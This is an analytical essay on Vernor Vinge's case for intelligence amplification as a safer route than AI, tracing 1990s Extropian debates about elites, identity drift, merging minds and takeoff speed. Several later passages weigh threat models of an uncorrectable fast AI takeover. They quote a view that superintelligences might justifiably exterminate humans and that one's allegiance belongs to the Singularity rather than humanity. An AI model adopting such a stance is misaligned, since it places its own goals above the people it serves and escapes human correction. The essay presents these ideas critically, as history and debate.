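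The gap in ability between the leaders and everyone else depends on the delay between them, measured in doubling times. Suppose the leaders' abilities double every ten years and everyone else follows the same path five years behind. The leaders are then always about 1.4 times as capable. If abilities double every year and the delay is still five years, the leaders are 32 times as capable, and the delay would have to fall to six months to bring the ratio back to about 1.4. A technology can therefore spread faster than any before it and still leave a wider gap.

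Sandberg found several forces that shorten the delay. Researchers publish results that anyone can use. Someone who sells information still has it afterwards, so both sides gain. Even an advanced group does better by trading with a less advanced one if each specialises. Sandberg's data also suggested that new technologies were spreading through society faster and faster. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone a "yuppie's teddy bear" because almost only the rich had one, but by 1998 owning one was no longer a sign of status. But people with advanced knowledge may trade it mainly with each other, and once nearly everyone has access to information technology, differences in skill at using it matter more.

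Sandberg also doubted that a small group could pull far ahead in everything. As knowledge grows, a project needs specialists from more fields, so a group must be above a certain size to keep developing on its own. He guessed that this minimum was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. A group that wanted to dominate everyone else with a single technology would need a lead large enough to prevent rivals from developing anything similar, and a way to detect them if they tried. It would also need a technology that no other could stop, and the will to use it even if desperate opponents struck back. The United States could not meet these conditions, even though it had nuclear weapons first. Sandberg thought superintelligence would also come out of many competing groups and early prototypes.

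These are good arguments about ordinary technologies, but amplification could weaken some of them. Many specialists are needed because a single human mind is limited, and amplification is supposed to raise those limits. Sandberg also dismissed the fear that gene therapy would turn the rich into a genetic upper class, since that would happen only if the therapy spread much more slowly than human generations pass. This reply works for a technology that takes decades to show its effects, but an implant or a software upgrade could give its users an advantage within weeks.

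Sandberg said he had made few assumptions about amplification. He said it would strongly increase the rate of growth but could also strongly increase the rate at which technologies spread. It was not obvious to him whether it would make people more different or more alike. Better trade, communication and education might affect which happens.

How serious the elite objection is probably depends on the method of amplification. Tools outside the body can spread as fast as software, and portable access to computers went from a luxury to something ordinary within a few decades. Devices that need brain surgery spread far more slowly. Neuralink had 21 users in 2026, though they were patients regaining lost abilities, not an elite. The objection would be much more serious if the strongest amplification came from implants than if it came from networks.

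Vinge replied to Sandberg that geography would matter less in future, because new infrastructure would be so much better and so easy to install that people would adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. But he thought the world might still end up with something like a "third-world" scattered all through it, "perhaps even city block by city block", and he expected acute social strains as a result. If so, amplified and unamplified people would be neighbours, and ordinary people would see every day what they lacked.

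Those left behind could do something about it only if the elite still needed them. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, argued in the same collection that it would, because a small group that moved beyond everyone's view would still have physical needs and would have to protect itself from an envious and angry majority. Vinge disagreed. He thought the transcendent minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on "the stay-behinds". If he was right, the majority could no longer penalize the elite for refusing to cooperate, and that threat was the one thing that gave the smarter players in the experiments a reason to cooperate.

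### Competition that losers survive

Vinge's essay *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (1996), written for a British science fiction convention, offered a more hopeful view of competition. He argued that the bloody picture of evolution captures at best one small aspect of it. Bacteria compete and eat one another, but they also exchange genes across a very wide range of types, so losers as well as winners contribute to later solutions. He compared bacteria to a library of some four billion years of answers, including many no longer in use. Companies also compete mainly through knowledge. When one fails, few of its people die, and they can use what they know elsewhere.

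Vinge thought these examples were a better guide to the world after the Singularity than the way humans treat animals. He imagined a network of billions of minds, many of them superhuman, that constantly merged and separated. With weaker boundaries between self and other, competition would be "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate". In 2010 he asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era, and said the answer might be the most important issue for long-term optimism. If selection acts on single minds, each of which can be destroyed, aggression may remain an advantage, but if it acts on ideas or temporary groups, minds could compete without killing each other.

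This partly answers the evolutionary objection, because how deadly competition is would then depend on what the losers stand to lose as well as on ancestry. But bacteria still die in enormous numbers, even though their genetic information survives. Companies compete under laws that forbid them to kill their rivals' employees, and Vinge did not say who would enforce such laws among superhuman minds. Most people would not be comforted to learn that their knowledge would outlive them, though a mind that cared little about the boundary between itself and others might be. The group mind in Swanwick's novel is like this, and Vinge admitted that a world with such minds would still be frightening, though it need not be cruel.

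## Whether a mind that keeps growing stays the person it was

Vinge had a deeper doubt about amplification, which would remain even if the first amplified people were kind. After warning about a sinister elite and evolutionary baggage in his 1993 paper, he wrote that the Singularity, besides displacing humans from their central place, contradicted "some of our most deeply held notions of being".

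To show this, he imagined his best case, a Singularity tailored to people's hopes, in which they could live as long as the universe lasts. Even then, he argued, the person who chose amplification might not last. If that is right, the good character of the first amplified people does little to guarantee how their successors will behave.

### Why a long-lived mind has to grow

Vinge began by claiming that a mind must grow to live forever, because one of fixed capacity would, within a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. He had found his most frightening picture of this in Larry Niven's story "The Ethics of Madness" (1967).

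He did not say what would run out first, but it is probably not storage. Suppose a person keeps everything they consciously take in, at the ten bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate, for sixteen hours a day. That would add up to about 26 megabytes a year, or 26 gigabytes in a thousand years. A brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells. If each held a single bit, together they could store more than 400,000 years of experience. Brains do not store experience this neatly, but the calculation suggests that a lack of storage alone would not produce a loop within a few thousand years.

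Vinge's example of the dog gives a better reason. If a thousand years of a dog's life would never add up to one human insight, a human mind presumably has a limited range too, and would eventually exhaust it. He made a similar point in his argument against confinement, where he said the fast prisoner would "probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At a million times human speed, three weeks is about 57,000 years of thought, more than ten times his other estimate of three thousand years, but he probably meant neither figure to be precise.

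A mind could also avoid boredom by forgetting. Someone who no longer remembers their first ten centuries can enjoy the same music again as if it were new. An observer would still see them repeating themselves, though they might be happy. But forgetting does not preserve the original person very well either, since they would eventually remember nothing of the life they had wanted to prolong.

In 1998 the Australian writer Damien Broderick defended the idea of indefinitely extended and constantly revised lives. Vinge agreed and said he could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand. To live a million or a billion, he would have to become "something greater, ultimately something much, much greater". He did not object to this, but he noted that immortality led to many of the same problems as increased intelligence. Strong amplification might make a person outgrow their original self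 within one ordinary lifetime, as an immortal might over a million years.

### Fellow-feeling with a former self

Vinge asked of a mind that has become great enough and looks back, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul ..." He left the question open, though it plainly suggests the answer "not much". He granted that the later being would be everything the original was, and vastly more. He also compared the mind's growth to Cairns-Smith's theory of the origin of life, in which the original person would correspond to the crystals that dropped out.

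A mind can contain its former self without caring what that self wanted. Adults remember being four, perhaps fondly, but they do not arrange their lives around what they wanted then. Yet many still love the people they loved at four. Ordinary growth changes only some motives, and Vinge gave no reason why greater growth should change them all.

Sympathy for one's former self is also different from kindness towards other people. Someone can be embarrassed by everything they did at fifteen and still be an excellent teacher of fifteen-year-olds. For ordinary people to be safe, the grown mind has to care about them, whatever it thinks of its own past. Vinge's question makes this less certain, because a shared past was one of the main reasons to expect the mind to care, but it does not show that the mind would be indifferent.

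Even if a person grew gradually and each version checked the next before going further, small losses could add up. If each step preserved 99% of what the person cared about, only 37% would be left after a hundred steps and less than 1% after five hundred, although no single step would have seemed alarming. Real losses need not build up like this. Some concerns may be much harder to dislodge than others, and a careful person could compare each new version with the first as well as with the one before it. That would require a reliable record of what the first version valued, and the later self would still have to think the comparison worth making.

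In his 1998 comments on Vinge's idea, Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. He thought it a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to revolt and choose a worthier goal. At most, such a tendency might be a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence would not necessarily share. This argument is less reassuring about amplified people than about a machine built with good values, because amplified people start with human psychology, and humans do sometimes abandon the values they grew up with.

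People outside the process might still predict some of what a grown mind would do. In *Singularity*, a post to the Extropians' email list, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) questioned the popular comparison that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects. He pointed out that a butterfly understands almost nothing about people but does reasonably well by treating them as large animals to avoid. People might similarly draw a few simple and correct conclusions about minds far beyond their own, though the butterfly's one correct conclusion is that people may be dangerous.

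Another member of the list, Michael Lorrey, suggested that the Singularity was a horizon. As people approached it, amplification would let them see further, so they would never reach it and would always think of themselves as human. Vinge replied that people who became greater than human might see it as a horizon and might adjust easily to the change. But the word implies that the traveller stays the same, and he doubted this if the change was large or fast enough. He compared it to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, which could be called enhancement of the embryo, though he thought that a poor description.

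The embryo illustrates a change too great for the word "enhanced", but it is a poor example of lost values because an embryo has none. A person about to undergo amplification has plans, loyalties and a conscience, and can try to safeguard them beforehand.

An uploaded mind could avoid the problem by growing very little. A human mind copied into a computer and run faster would be only weakly superhuman, and Vinge thought the mind itself "would not become much greater". Its immortality would be limited to what its original design allowed. Such a mind would have a good chance of remaining recognisably the same person, but by his earlier argument it would sooner or later begin to repeat itself.

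### Selves that merge and divide

Vinge thought that fast communication would raise the same problem more directly. Speech and writing are very slow compared with communication within a brain, which makes it easy to tell where one mind stops and another starts. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than that of speech. If two minds exchanged thoughts as quickly as the parts of a single mind do, there would be little reason to count them as two. They could become separate again by slowing the connection. He also expected such minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to expand or contract their self-awareness to suit the problem at hand.

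He thought AI researchers were already attacking the idea of self-awareness by treating it as a kind of delusion, and that amplification would also undercut the importance of the ego by giving people the means to take it apart. By 1998 he was drawing partly on distributed computing, in which many machines share a task and run short-lived, changeable programs. He imagined such a system in which some of the programs were at least as powerful as a human mind. This made it hard for him to describe the future as "us" simply moving along to better things.

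A woman might promise her neighbours never to take their land, then copy herself to work on two projects at once. One copy later merges with a stranger who made no such promise, and the combined mind needs the land. It remembers making the promise, but it also remembers a life in which it made no such promise. The neighbours trusted a particular person, and it is unclear whether that person has broken her word, changed her mind or ceased to exist.

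Selves that can be copied and merged weaken the claim that humane motives would survive amplification. The claim is easiest to understand if one lasting person keeps or loses those motives. They could survive without such a person, since a thousand copies of someone kind would carry a great deal of kindness into the future. But ordinary people's experience would then depend on which motives were copied most often and which prevailed when minds merged, and a mind eager to copy itself might spread faster than a kind one.

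Vinge came close to this point in 2010 when he asked about the unit of natural selection. He added that people might be able to create an answer as well as find one. They might, for instance, agree on rules about who may copy or absorb whom. Vinge didn't propose such rules, and they would face the same competition that he thought would defeat other agreements.

All of this depends on connections that do not exist. Someone who uses a telephone or an AI system still has a mind with clear boundaries, and if conscious thought is limited to about ten bits per second, faster links between adult brains might not merge them. Vinge was writing about strong superhumanity, and his doubt applies much less to the modest forms of amplification that people use.

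### A frame built for separate minds

Vinge saw that his vision could look like some of humanity's happiest dreams, an unending place where people truly know one another. It also looked a lot like his own worst case, in which human-level minds serve as parts of larger ones. An outsider might find it very hard to tell a person who willingly joined a larger mind from a component the larger mind made for its own use.

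He did not choose between the two views. He thought the new era was too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which he said was based on "isolated, immutable minds" connected only slowly. Much of ordinary morality relies on separate, lasting people. To punish a thief, a court has to find the same person who stole. Killing someone is terrible partly because nobody else can carry on that life. But if a copy lives for a week and then merges its memories back into the original, it is unclear whether anyone has died.

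Vinge's description of the old moral frame is too narrow. People change a great deal over a lifetime, and moral rules already allow for this. Pain seems bad whether or not the mind that feels it has clear boundaries. The people who refuse amplification would still be separate minds with slow connections, so the old frame would still apply to whatever the new minds did to them. A merged mind that starved a village would be doing evil in the ordinary sense, however strange its inner life.

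Vinge did not think ethics would disappear, and he expected research on amplification and fast communication to improve people's understanding of it. He saw "just the glimmerings" of suitable principles. One possible principle was to distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Selfhood would then be a matter of degree, and a mind closely linked to another would have almost as much reason to look after it as to look after itself. Ordinary people would do badly under such a rule because they have the slowest connections to everyone else.

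### What the losers leave behind

Vinge's most hopeful answer to the loss of a lasting self is in his 1996 essay, where he described competition among bacteria and among companies, in which the losers still contribute to what follows. He thought evolution seemed so unpleasant largely because animals have a strong sense of where the self ends. If that boundary weakens, a mind that loses a contest might partly survive by contributing to the mind that won.

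The essay also describes how the size of a self might change. Bacteria are all small, but companies range from tiny to enormous, and they grow, merge and break up. Vinge imagined that superhuman minds would change in the same way as companies, combining temporarily to solve a very complex problem and then dividing into "smaller souls", perhaps of merely human size, for tasks that involved moving around or working with poor connections. He admitted that such a world would undermine what most people regard as the bedrock of their existence.

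Vinge cited the survival of bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen as evidence that old solutions are not forgotten. The example supports his point, but it is less cheerful than he made it sound. These bacteria had dominated the planet until almost two billion years ago, when free oxygen poisoned the atmosphere for them and drove them from the open surface. Today they survive in places without oxygen, such as mud. If unamplified people survived in a similar way, a biologist might report that nothing had been lost, but the people themselves would probably disagree.

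Gene exchange also preserves only part of the donor. A bacterium can pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from a dead cell, and the gene spreads because it is useful to the bacteria that carry it. Similarly, a mind that absorbed another would have reason to keep the skills and discoveries it could use, but less reason to keep the other mind's hopes, especially if they conflicted with its own.

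The comparison with companies has a more serious flaw. When a company fails, its employees are unhappy, but they go home to their families and look for other work. Competition between companies is fairly gentle because the people in them remain separate from the companies and from one another. In Vinge's future, the people themselves would merge and divide, so the reassurance in his analogy depends on boundaries that he expected to weaken.

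Damien Sullivan, who posted to the same discussion as Finney, thought the analogy was so good that the Singularity had in a sense already happened. Companies in Silicon Valley were constantly forming, merging and dissolving, and groups of people could build aircraft that no single person fully understood. Direct links between brains might make such groups more efficient and perhaps more honest, since their members would have less self-interest, but he thought the type of process would stay the same. He added that human beings might dissolve into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist saw only a modest increase in national income.

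Sullivan was partly joking about definitions of the Singularity when he wrote this, but he identified what Vinge's optimism leaves out. Output, knowledge and inventiveness could all increase while the people who had cared about them disappeared. In 1993 Vinge wrote that much of what people value need never be lost, and he listed knowledge, memory and thought. Most people would add their children, their friends and the things they are trying to finish. A mind that absorbed a mother's memories would know her daughter's birthday and every illness the girl had been through, but it might not want to call her.

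Vinge could reply that a more complete merger would carry over the love as well as the memories. That may be possible, and it would make the loss much smaller. But something more than knowledge would then have to survive, and neither bacteria nor companies show how it could. He also wrote only that knowledge "need never be lost", which leaves the winners free not to keep it.

### The Meta-Golden Rule

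Vinge saw another glimmer of a suitable ethics in Good's Meta-Golden Rule, the principle that one should treat inferiors as one would want superiors to treat oneself. He remembered hearing of it in the 1960s. When he looked for the source, people on the Internet pointed him to related work on "metalaw", the rules that might govern dealings with extraterrestrials.

A numerical example helps show why Vinge found the rule's benefit so hard to state. Suppose that leaving ordinary people in peace takes 1 unit of a superhuman mind's resources, and that decent treatment by a still greater mind would be worth 1,000 units to it. Kindness is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of decent treatment by more than a tenth of a percentage point. That threshold is low, but kindness can meet it only if the greater mind learns of the kindness and cares about it.

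A later idea in decision theory might remove that condition. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes the argument that a player in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent, because doing so makes the opponent more likely to cooperate too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". Neither player has to observe or reward the other, as long as they reason alike. If the argument extends to Good's rule, a mind that decides to be kind to its inferiors would have some evidence that its superiors, facing the same decision, will also be kind.

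Decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence is a good reason to act. Even if it is, the argument works only between minds that reason in similar ways, and Vinge expected minds at different levels to be profoundly different. The argument therefore becomes less convincing as the gap between levels grows, and is least convincing between the highest minds and ordinary people, who need the protection most.

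Vinge's argument about growth suggests another benefit of respecting lesser minds, though he did not mention it. A mind that keeps growing will one day be surpassed by its later self. If it wants that later self to respect what it cares about now, it has a reason to make respect for lesser minds part of its character before it grows. It can influence how this superior mind behaves because it will become that mind. Whether the respect would last is the same question as whether any other motive would.

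### Chislenko's process and Vinge's concession

One reply to the problem comes from the transhumanist writer Alexander Chislenko, in the comments Hanson collected in 1998 in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Chislenko agreed that rapid transformation threatened to destroy most of the things people identify with. He used the term "death forward" for changing something beyond recognition, which looks much like destroying it even if every change is an improvement. But he considered this a subjective problem with a simple subjective solution, which was for people to give up the outdated idea of a static identity and think of themselves as processes.

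This advice is sensible for someone afraid of ceasing to exist. People already accept that they are not quite who they were at ten, and a person who identifies with the whole course of their development has less to fear from its next stage. But the advice doesn't protect other people, because a generous woman could become a mind indifferent to human beings through one continuous process, and she might never feel that she had died.

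Chislenko wanted a diverse society of minds that coordinated without coercion and had sophisticated safeguards, and he urged people to study contracts, game theory and multi-agent systems to build one. Safety would then come from the rules between minds, so others would not have to rely on any one mind keeping its identity or original motives. If such rules worked, they could restrain artificial minds as well as amplified ones, so they would not be a particular reason to prefer amplification.

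Vinge's concession to Robin Hanson better supports the idea that a person could survive amplification. Hanson had objected to the claim that humans could never understand superhuman minds. Vinge replied that his intuition still supported the claim, but that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a human mind is probably a very small part of what goes on in it. The same might be true of a superhuman, whose self-aware part might be no greater than a human intellect.

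Such a superhuman would be "a lot like a human, but with extraordinarily good 'intuition'". Vinge's description drew on the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's view of a mind as a society of simpler agents. The superhuman's inner society would be vastly more complicated than ours and would process enormous amounts of information unconsciously. An "apex agent" would make decisions based on what the others sent up, and it might not seem much deeper than a person. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, noted with approval that Vinge now acknowledged this possibility.

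If Vinge's description is right, the part of the mind that makes decisions would not have to outgrow the original person. A woman might keep her character, attachments and sense of who she was, while answers came to her from a much larger system, as the right word comes to a fluent speaker. This resembles Brin's neo-neocortex.

But intuition includes the feeling that one thing matters and another can wait, and people often act on such feelings without examining them. If the new agents below her awareness controlled which facts reached her and how urgent they seemed, they could change what she did without changing anything she would recognise as her values. Sullivan compared the arrangement to a company whose human chief executive bases decisions on superhuman amounts of processing. He noted that chief executives can be foolish or misinformed, and that direct links between brains would not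 guarantee anyone's sanity.

The apex agent would also have a fixed capacity, so Vinge's first argument applies to it. It might begin to repeat itself after a few thousand years, unless its ever-richer intuitions kept giving it new things to think about. This may hardly matter for other people's safety. If amplified people have to steer events only through the early stages, they need to remain themselves only for decades or centuries.

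Vinge returned to the question twelve days after Hanson welcomed his concession, when he posted his comparison with the embryo.

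## How the Extropians answered in the 1990s

Vinge posted the embryo comparison to the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist movement whose members hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Only a few of them shared his hope that amplification would be the safer path, even though they knew his ideas well and wanted amplification for themselves. The most forceful writer on the list argued that AI was safer.

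### A movement in favour of amplification

The Extropian movement began in 1988, when Max More, a British philosopher then known as Max T. O'Connor, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed* gives the issue's print run as 50 copies and lists intelligence augmentation among the magazine's subjects, along with life extension, uploading and space exploration. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) defined "extropy" as a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement.

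More had been revising these principles for years. The Lifeboat Foundation reprints a version dated 7 August 1992, almost eight months before Vinge's talk. Its first principle, Boundless Expansion, means seeking more intelligence, wisdom and personal power, an unlimited lifespan, and the removal of biological and psychological limits. The second, Self-Transformation, is a commitment to continual moral, intellectual and physical improvement. *Principles Of Extropy* quotes version 2.5, which *Extropy* published in 1993. By then, Self-Transformation included "biological and neurological augmentation".

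Max More therefore recommended amplification as part of living well. People who already want it for that reason don't need a safety argument, and may never ask whether it is safer than the alternative. He wanted people to improve morally as well as intellectually, which would help with Vinge's worry about inherited aggression, but no one knows how to do it.

*Extropy* had published 17 issues by 1996, and the contents listed in Reboil's *Extropy* show that amplification came up often. More's article "Technological Self-Transformation" appeared in issue 10, in the same year as Vinge's talk. In the next issue, Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, wrote about uploading. In issue 13 (1994), Robin Hanson asked what would happen if uploads came before AI. In issue 16 (1996), Alexander Chislenko wrote about software to filter information and enhance perception. A column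 on biotech enhancement covered Prozac and melatonin.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Amplifying Cognition* (2015) records a talk on extending memory and intelligence at the Extropians' third conference, in San Jose in August 1997. The *Transhuman Page* linked to Vinge's paper, with a note that it was about how AI and intelligence amplification could lead to a singularity. The note treats amplification as another route to the singularity and does not mention safety.

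### The discussion of September 1998

Hanson collected the 1998 comments on Vinge's idea because he thought people discussing the singularity covered too many topics to examine any of them properly. He invited 34 people, and 13 responded. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians list. I. J. Good, Eric Drexler, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec were among the invitees who did not comment. Hanson did not invite Douglas Engelbart, even though Engelbart had worked on amplification.

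The commentators hardly discussed amplification as a safety measure. Vinge noticed that they mostly attacked his claim that people could not understand superhuman minds, whereas earlier critics had usually doubted that anyone could build a human-level mind. Several commentators mentioned augmented people or uploads, but only one compared how dangerous the routes were, and he preferred AI.

Vinge did not direct the Extropians to the question of whether amplification was the safer path. He summed up his position in two points: superhuman intelligence might well arrive if progress continued for a few more years, and progress would then be harder to understand than in the past. Neither point depends on which route people take to superhuman intelligence. In his reply to More, he wrote that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one, but he did not say that amplification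 would make it more likely.

Vinge was also less confident in amplification than he had been in 1993, when he called it very likely an easier road than AI. In a post to the list on 16 September, he ranked the possibilities by likelihood, while warning that such bets were foolish. He ranked a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first. No singularity at all was second, because engineers might fail to manage complexity. Amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the idea that people and their machines are already merging into one worldwide organism. He agreed that amplification might develop slowly but thought it could become explosive once it arrived. It might also surprise the public, since it could come out of research that did not seem relevant.

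That day Hanson conceded that he had failed to focus the discussion on Vinge's analysis. Two days later another participant, Eliezer Yudkowsky, posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which a mathematician, an economist and a nanotechnologist each see the Singularity in terms of their own profession.

The argument about unknowability was still relevant to safety. Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to bring it about in a desirable way. Vinge's preference for participation faces the same difficulty, because expecting amplified people to treat others better than machines would requires predicting something about both.

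### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More described a future that would suit Vinge's hopes for amplification, though he mainly wanted to show that Vinge exaggerated the speed of change. He was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would quickly lead to anything much smarter. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and that cognitive scientists have not yet used it to reach a higher level. An AI that thinks faster has less of an advantage than it seems to, because people can divide a problem among many researchers.

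More also thought that even a superintelligence would need money, other people's cooperation and the results of experiments. If a project took nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, a mind a million times faster would finish the thinking in about five minutes, but the project would still take a year. More noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly rose, because they had to reorganise their work first.

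He thought superintelligence would most likely come from better integration of people and machines, and could then spread quickly. A single superintelligence would exist among billions of augmented people and the corporations that linked their minds. He summed this up as "a Surge, not a Singularity".

If More was right, the change would be gradual and widely shared, and many people would keep pace with it, as Vinge's argument requires. But More also thought that many superintelligences would change the world faster than a few, so spreading amplification widely would make the surge faster as well as fairer. The other limit on its speed that he described, the need to work with slower partners, weakens as machines take over the partners' work. He recognised part of this, and made an exception for a world in which advanced nanotechnology and robotics came before the superintelligence.

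Hanson objected to the idea of a runaway itself. He described an engineer who repeatedly works on becoming 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard while the engineer improves, each step takes slightly less time than the last. If the first step takes a month, the steps add up to 101 months, at which point the engineer's intelligence would be infinite.

But engineers usually make the easiest improvements first. If each step made the next one 1% harder, every step would take a month and intelligence would double about every six years. If each step made the next one 2% harder, intelligence would rise by roughly the same amount each month, so the percentage gain would keep shrinking. Hanson thought the evidence favoured something like this. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades, but chips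 had not improved any faster because they had become harder to design.

The engineers are an example of amplification, so the objection applies directly to Vinge's case. It suggests that better tools would not suddenly put a small group far ahead, but also that amplified people might have to work hard just to maintain the usual rate of progress. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a similar point on the list. He argued that layout and simulation programs already enhance chip designers, and that each generation of chips helps people design the next. This process had so far been only exponential, and he saw no reason for it to become explosive.

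Hanson (1996), in *What is Intelligence?*, had already debated this with Eugene Leitl, another member of the list. Hanson gave the example of research feeding back into education, which makes humanity better at learning as it learns more, without causing an explosion. Leitl answered that individual intelligence had stayed almost constant throughout, and only cooperation had improved. This is a good reply, because computers and better schools help people use the minds they have, while a change to the brain could remove limits that no school or tool had touched. But it shows only that the past is a poor guide to this kind of change, not that the change would be explosive.

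Hal Finney raised a danger that could exist even without a runaway. New ideas might leave the laboratories much faster than society could absorb them, producing a "social shear" in which some people pushed ahead, others hung back and a third group tried to hold society together. He added that shear strain often ends in catastrophe. Hanson replied that people had always had more ideas than they could carry out.

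### Makers' values and people who keep moving

Bostrom thought people could predict a good deal about the new era from the values of those who created it. Superintelligences would "be created by us, or might even be us", so people should be able to influence what they wanted. Unless someone made a serious mistake, a superintelligence would have its creators' values, and its technology would let it reshape the world to match those values.

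This gives people a way to influence the future without amplifying anyone. A well-made machine could carry on human values as an amplified person might, and Bostrom expected such a machine to keep them. David Brin similarly asked in his comment whether people could design artificial successors that would think of themselves as human.

The danger then depends on how easy it is to make a serious mistake. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could have the sole goal of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and he found this implausible only because nobody would have a reason to build one. A machine could also end up with such a goal because its makers poorly described what they wanted. An upload would avoid that mistake because an accurate copy of a brain would include its values, so nobody would have to describe them.

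Bostrom discussed uploads only to predict the order of events. He thought once the hardware was good enough, people would probably learn to build AI from scratch within a few years. If the software proved very hard to write, the first superintelligences might be sped-up uploads of outstanding people. He did not say whether he thought this would be safer. Copying a person would preserve their faults, and he expected the values of the most influential people of the time to prevail, which would do little to reassure anyone worried about an elite.

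Sullivan was more optimistic about ordinary people. He doubted that a superhuman mind could think anything that an open-minded person with enough time and information could not understand. He compared the gap between human minds and greater ones to the gap between a computer with little memory and one with a lot, not the gap between a wristwatch and a computer. He argued that progress bewilders people who stand still, as modern life might bewilder a hunter-gatherer, but that the people who cause it and follow it closely change too. He found it implausible that they would be unable to follow events as they happened, and thought "the rest of the human race can come along as well", though perhaps only with much better education.

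This is close to the reasoning Vinge later called comforting, and it has the same weakness, which is that understanding something in principle takes time. Sullivan acknowledged that beings who thought a thousand times faster might "arise and swamp us all". His argument supports amplification if the main obstacle to keeping up is education or memory, but if the obstacle is speed, people at the leading edge would fall behind almost as quickly as everyone else.

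### Yudkowsky's case for the fast route

Yudkowsky, a self-taught American programmer who turned nineteen during the discussion, was the commentator who compared the dangers. He wasn't against enhancing people. In *Nanotechnology*, a message from November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) told a technologist interviewed by *Fortune* that enhancing intelligence would be far more powerful than the material abundance nanotechnology promised. People might speed up their neurons, add new ones and rearrange them, and he saw no reason why short-term memory should hold only seven items.

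Yudkowsky (1998) even thought enhancement would be fairly easy. In *Singularity Analysis*, he suggested that giving a mental ability more neurons would let a person think faster and in finer detail. He guessed that the brain could make good use of at least twice the usual number. Evolution had not supplied them because a larger brain needs more food, and the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy. He admitted that the claim would be hard to prove without experiments.

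Eliezer Yudkowsky thought AI had an advantage that no enhanced brain could match. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less capable than a person but could rewrite itself, using each improvement to make the next. It would combine conscious thought with the speed and precision of a computer. He compared this to a Kasparov who wonders how to get his queen to a certain square, loses awareness for a fraction of a second while Deep Blue's machinery examines a million moves, and then has the answer. Such a mind would also perceive program code as directly as people see shapes. People can't redesign their own brains like this, and he thought that if he suddenly could, he would probably cripple himself before getting far.

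Yudkowsky took More's doubts seriously. He conceded that any mind might get stuck at the human level, since humans are all of roughly similar intelligence. He thought an AI would more likely get stuck below that level, then break through and pass humans rapidly. If it did stop at the human level, he expected it to break through within ten years.

In his comment for Hanson, he used this difference in speed to argue that going straight to AI would be safer, because it would avoid the dangers of the first of the Singularity's two stages. That stage begins when an enhanced person, or someone superhuman in at least one area, starts "complicating history". Progress speeds up, societies tear apart and there is a threat of nanotechnology war, which he considered worse than nuclear annihilation. This could last a generation. Then the enhanced people write a seed AI, usually in under a year, and the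 second stage may take a fraction of a second.

Vinge valued a slow transition because it would give people time to notice mistakes, but Yudkowsky thought it would give people with terrible weapons time to destroy themselves. Both dangers are real, and which matters more depends on whether the new minds or the conflicts before they arrive are more likely to kill people. A fast route reduces the danger from conflict but exposes people to the full danger from the new minds, since nobody could correct an AI that went wrong in a fraction of a second.

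Yudkowsky accepted this because he thought superintelligences would be better able to discover the good and act on it. He did not know what the ultimate good was, so he made greater intelligence his interim goal. He wrote that if superintelligences exterminated people, their reasons would be so compelling that the victims would agree if they were equally intelligent. He declared that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity".

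He openly stated his main assumption, that moral questions have true answers. He admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality were instead a product of evolution that differed between observers. But even if moral truths exist, a mind could know them without caring about them, just as a person can tell a lie knowing it is wrong. He thought that rational goals should take precedence, but gave little reason why any sufficiently intelligent mind would share that priority.

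This also explains why he opposed building in concern for people. An AI told to serve humans might come to take "humans" to mean robots or "serve" to mean exterminate, and it would keep acting even after its thinking had gone wrong. He preferred to give it only goals it could justify by reasoning, so that it would become inert if its reasoning collapsed. The plan protects people from an AI whose reasoning fails completely, but not from one that reasons well and concludes that people are in the way.

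Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment and thought this should make him careful. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was both good and almost inevitable, and Vinge noted that many of the most successful ideologies had relied on the same two claims, whether or not they were true.

### Den Otter asks what is safer

The most direct case for amplification came from den Otter, a member of the Extropians list, who proposed in September 1998 that people should create superintelligence only by gradually uploading and augmenting humans. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in the thread *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that this was "Too damn slow". He estimated that each round of brain enhancement would take at least a decade, since it would have to start in infancy to be really effective. He also trusted humans even less than AIs, and he expected the first enhanced people to simply build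 AIs, because he thought designing a new mind was easier than untangling an evolved one.

Den Otter (1998) replied the next day, agreeing that AI would very likely be easier but arguing that the question should be "what's safer". In Den Otter's view, anyone who used AI to cause a singularity would hand over control, while people who enhanced themselves would keep a fair amount of it, with "no guarantees, but certainly a fighting chance", and people at least know what humans are like. Den Otter proposed comparing the chance of a worldwide disaster during the extra months or years that enhancement would take with the chance that AI would kill everyone. Moving into space would reduce the risk from such a disaster, and ending ageing by other means would remove most of the reason to hurry.

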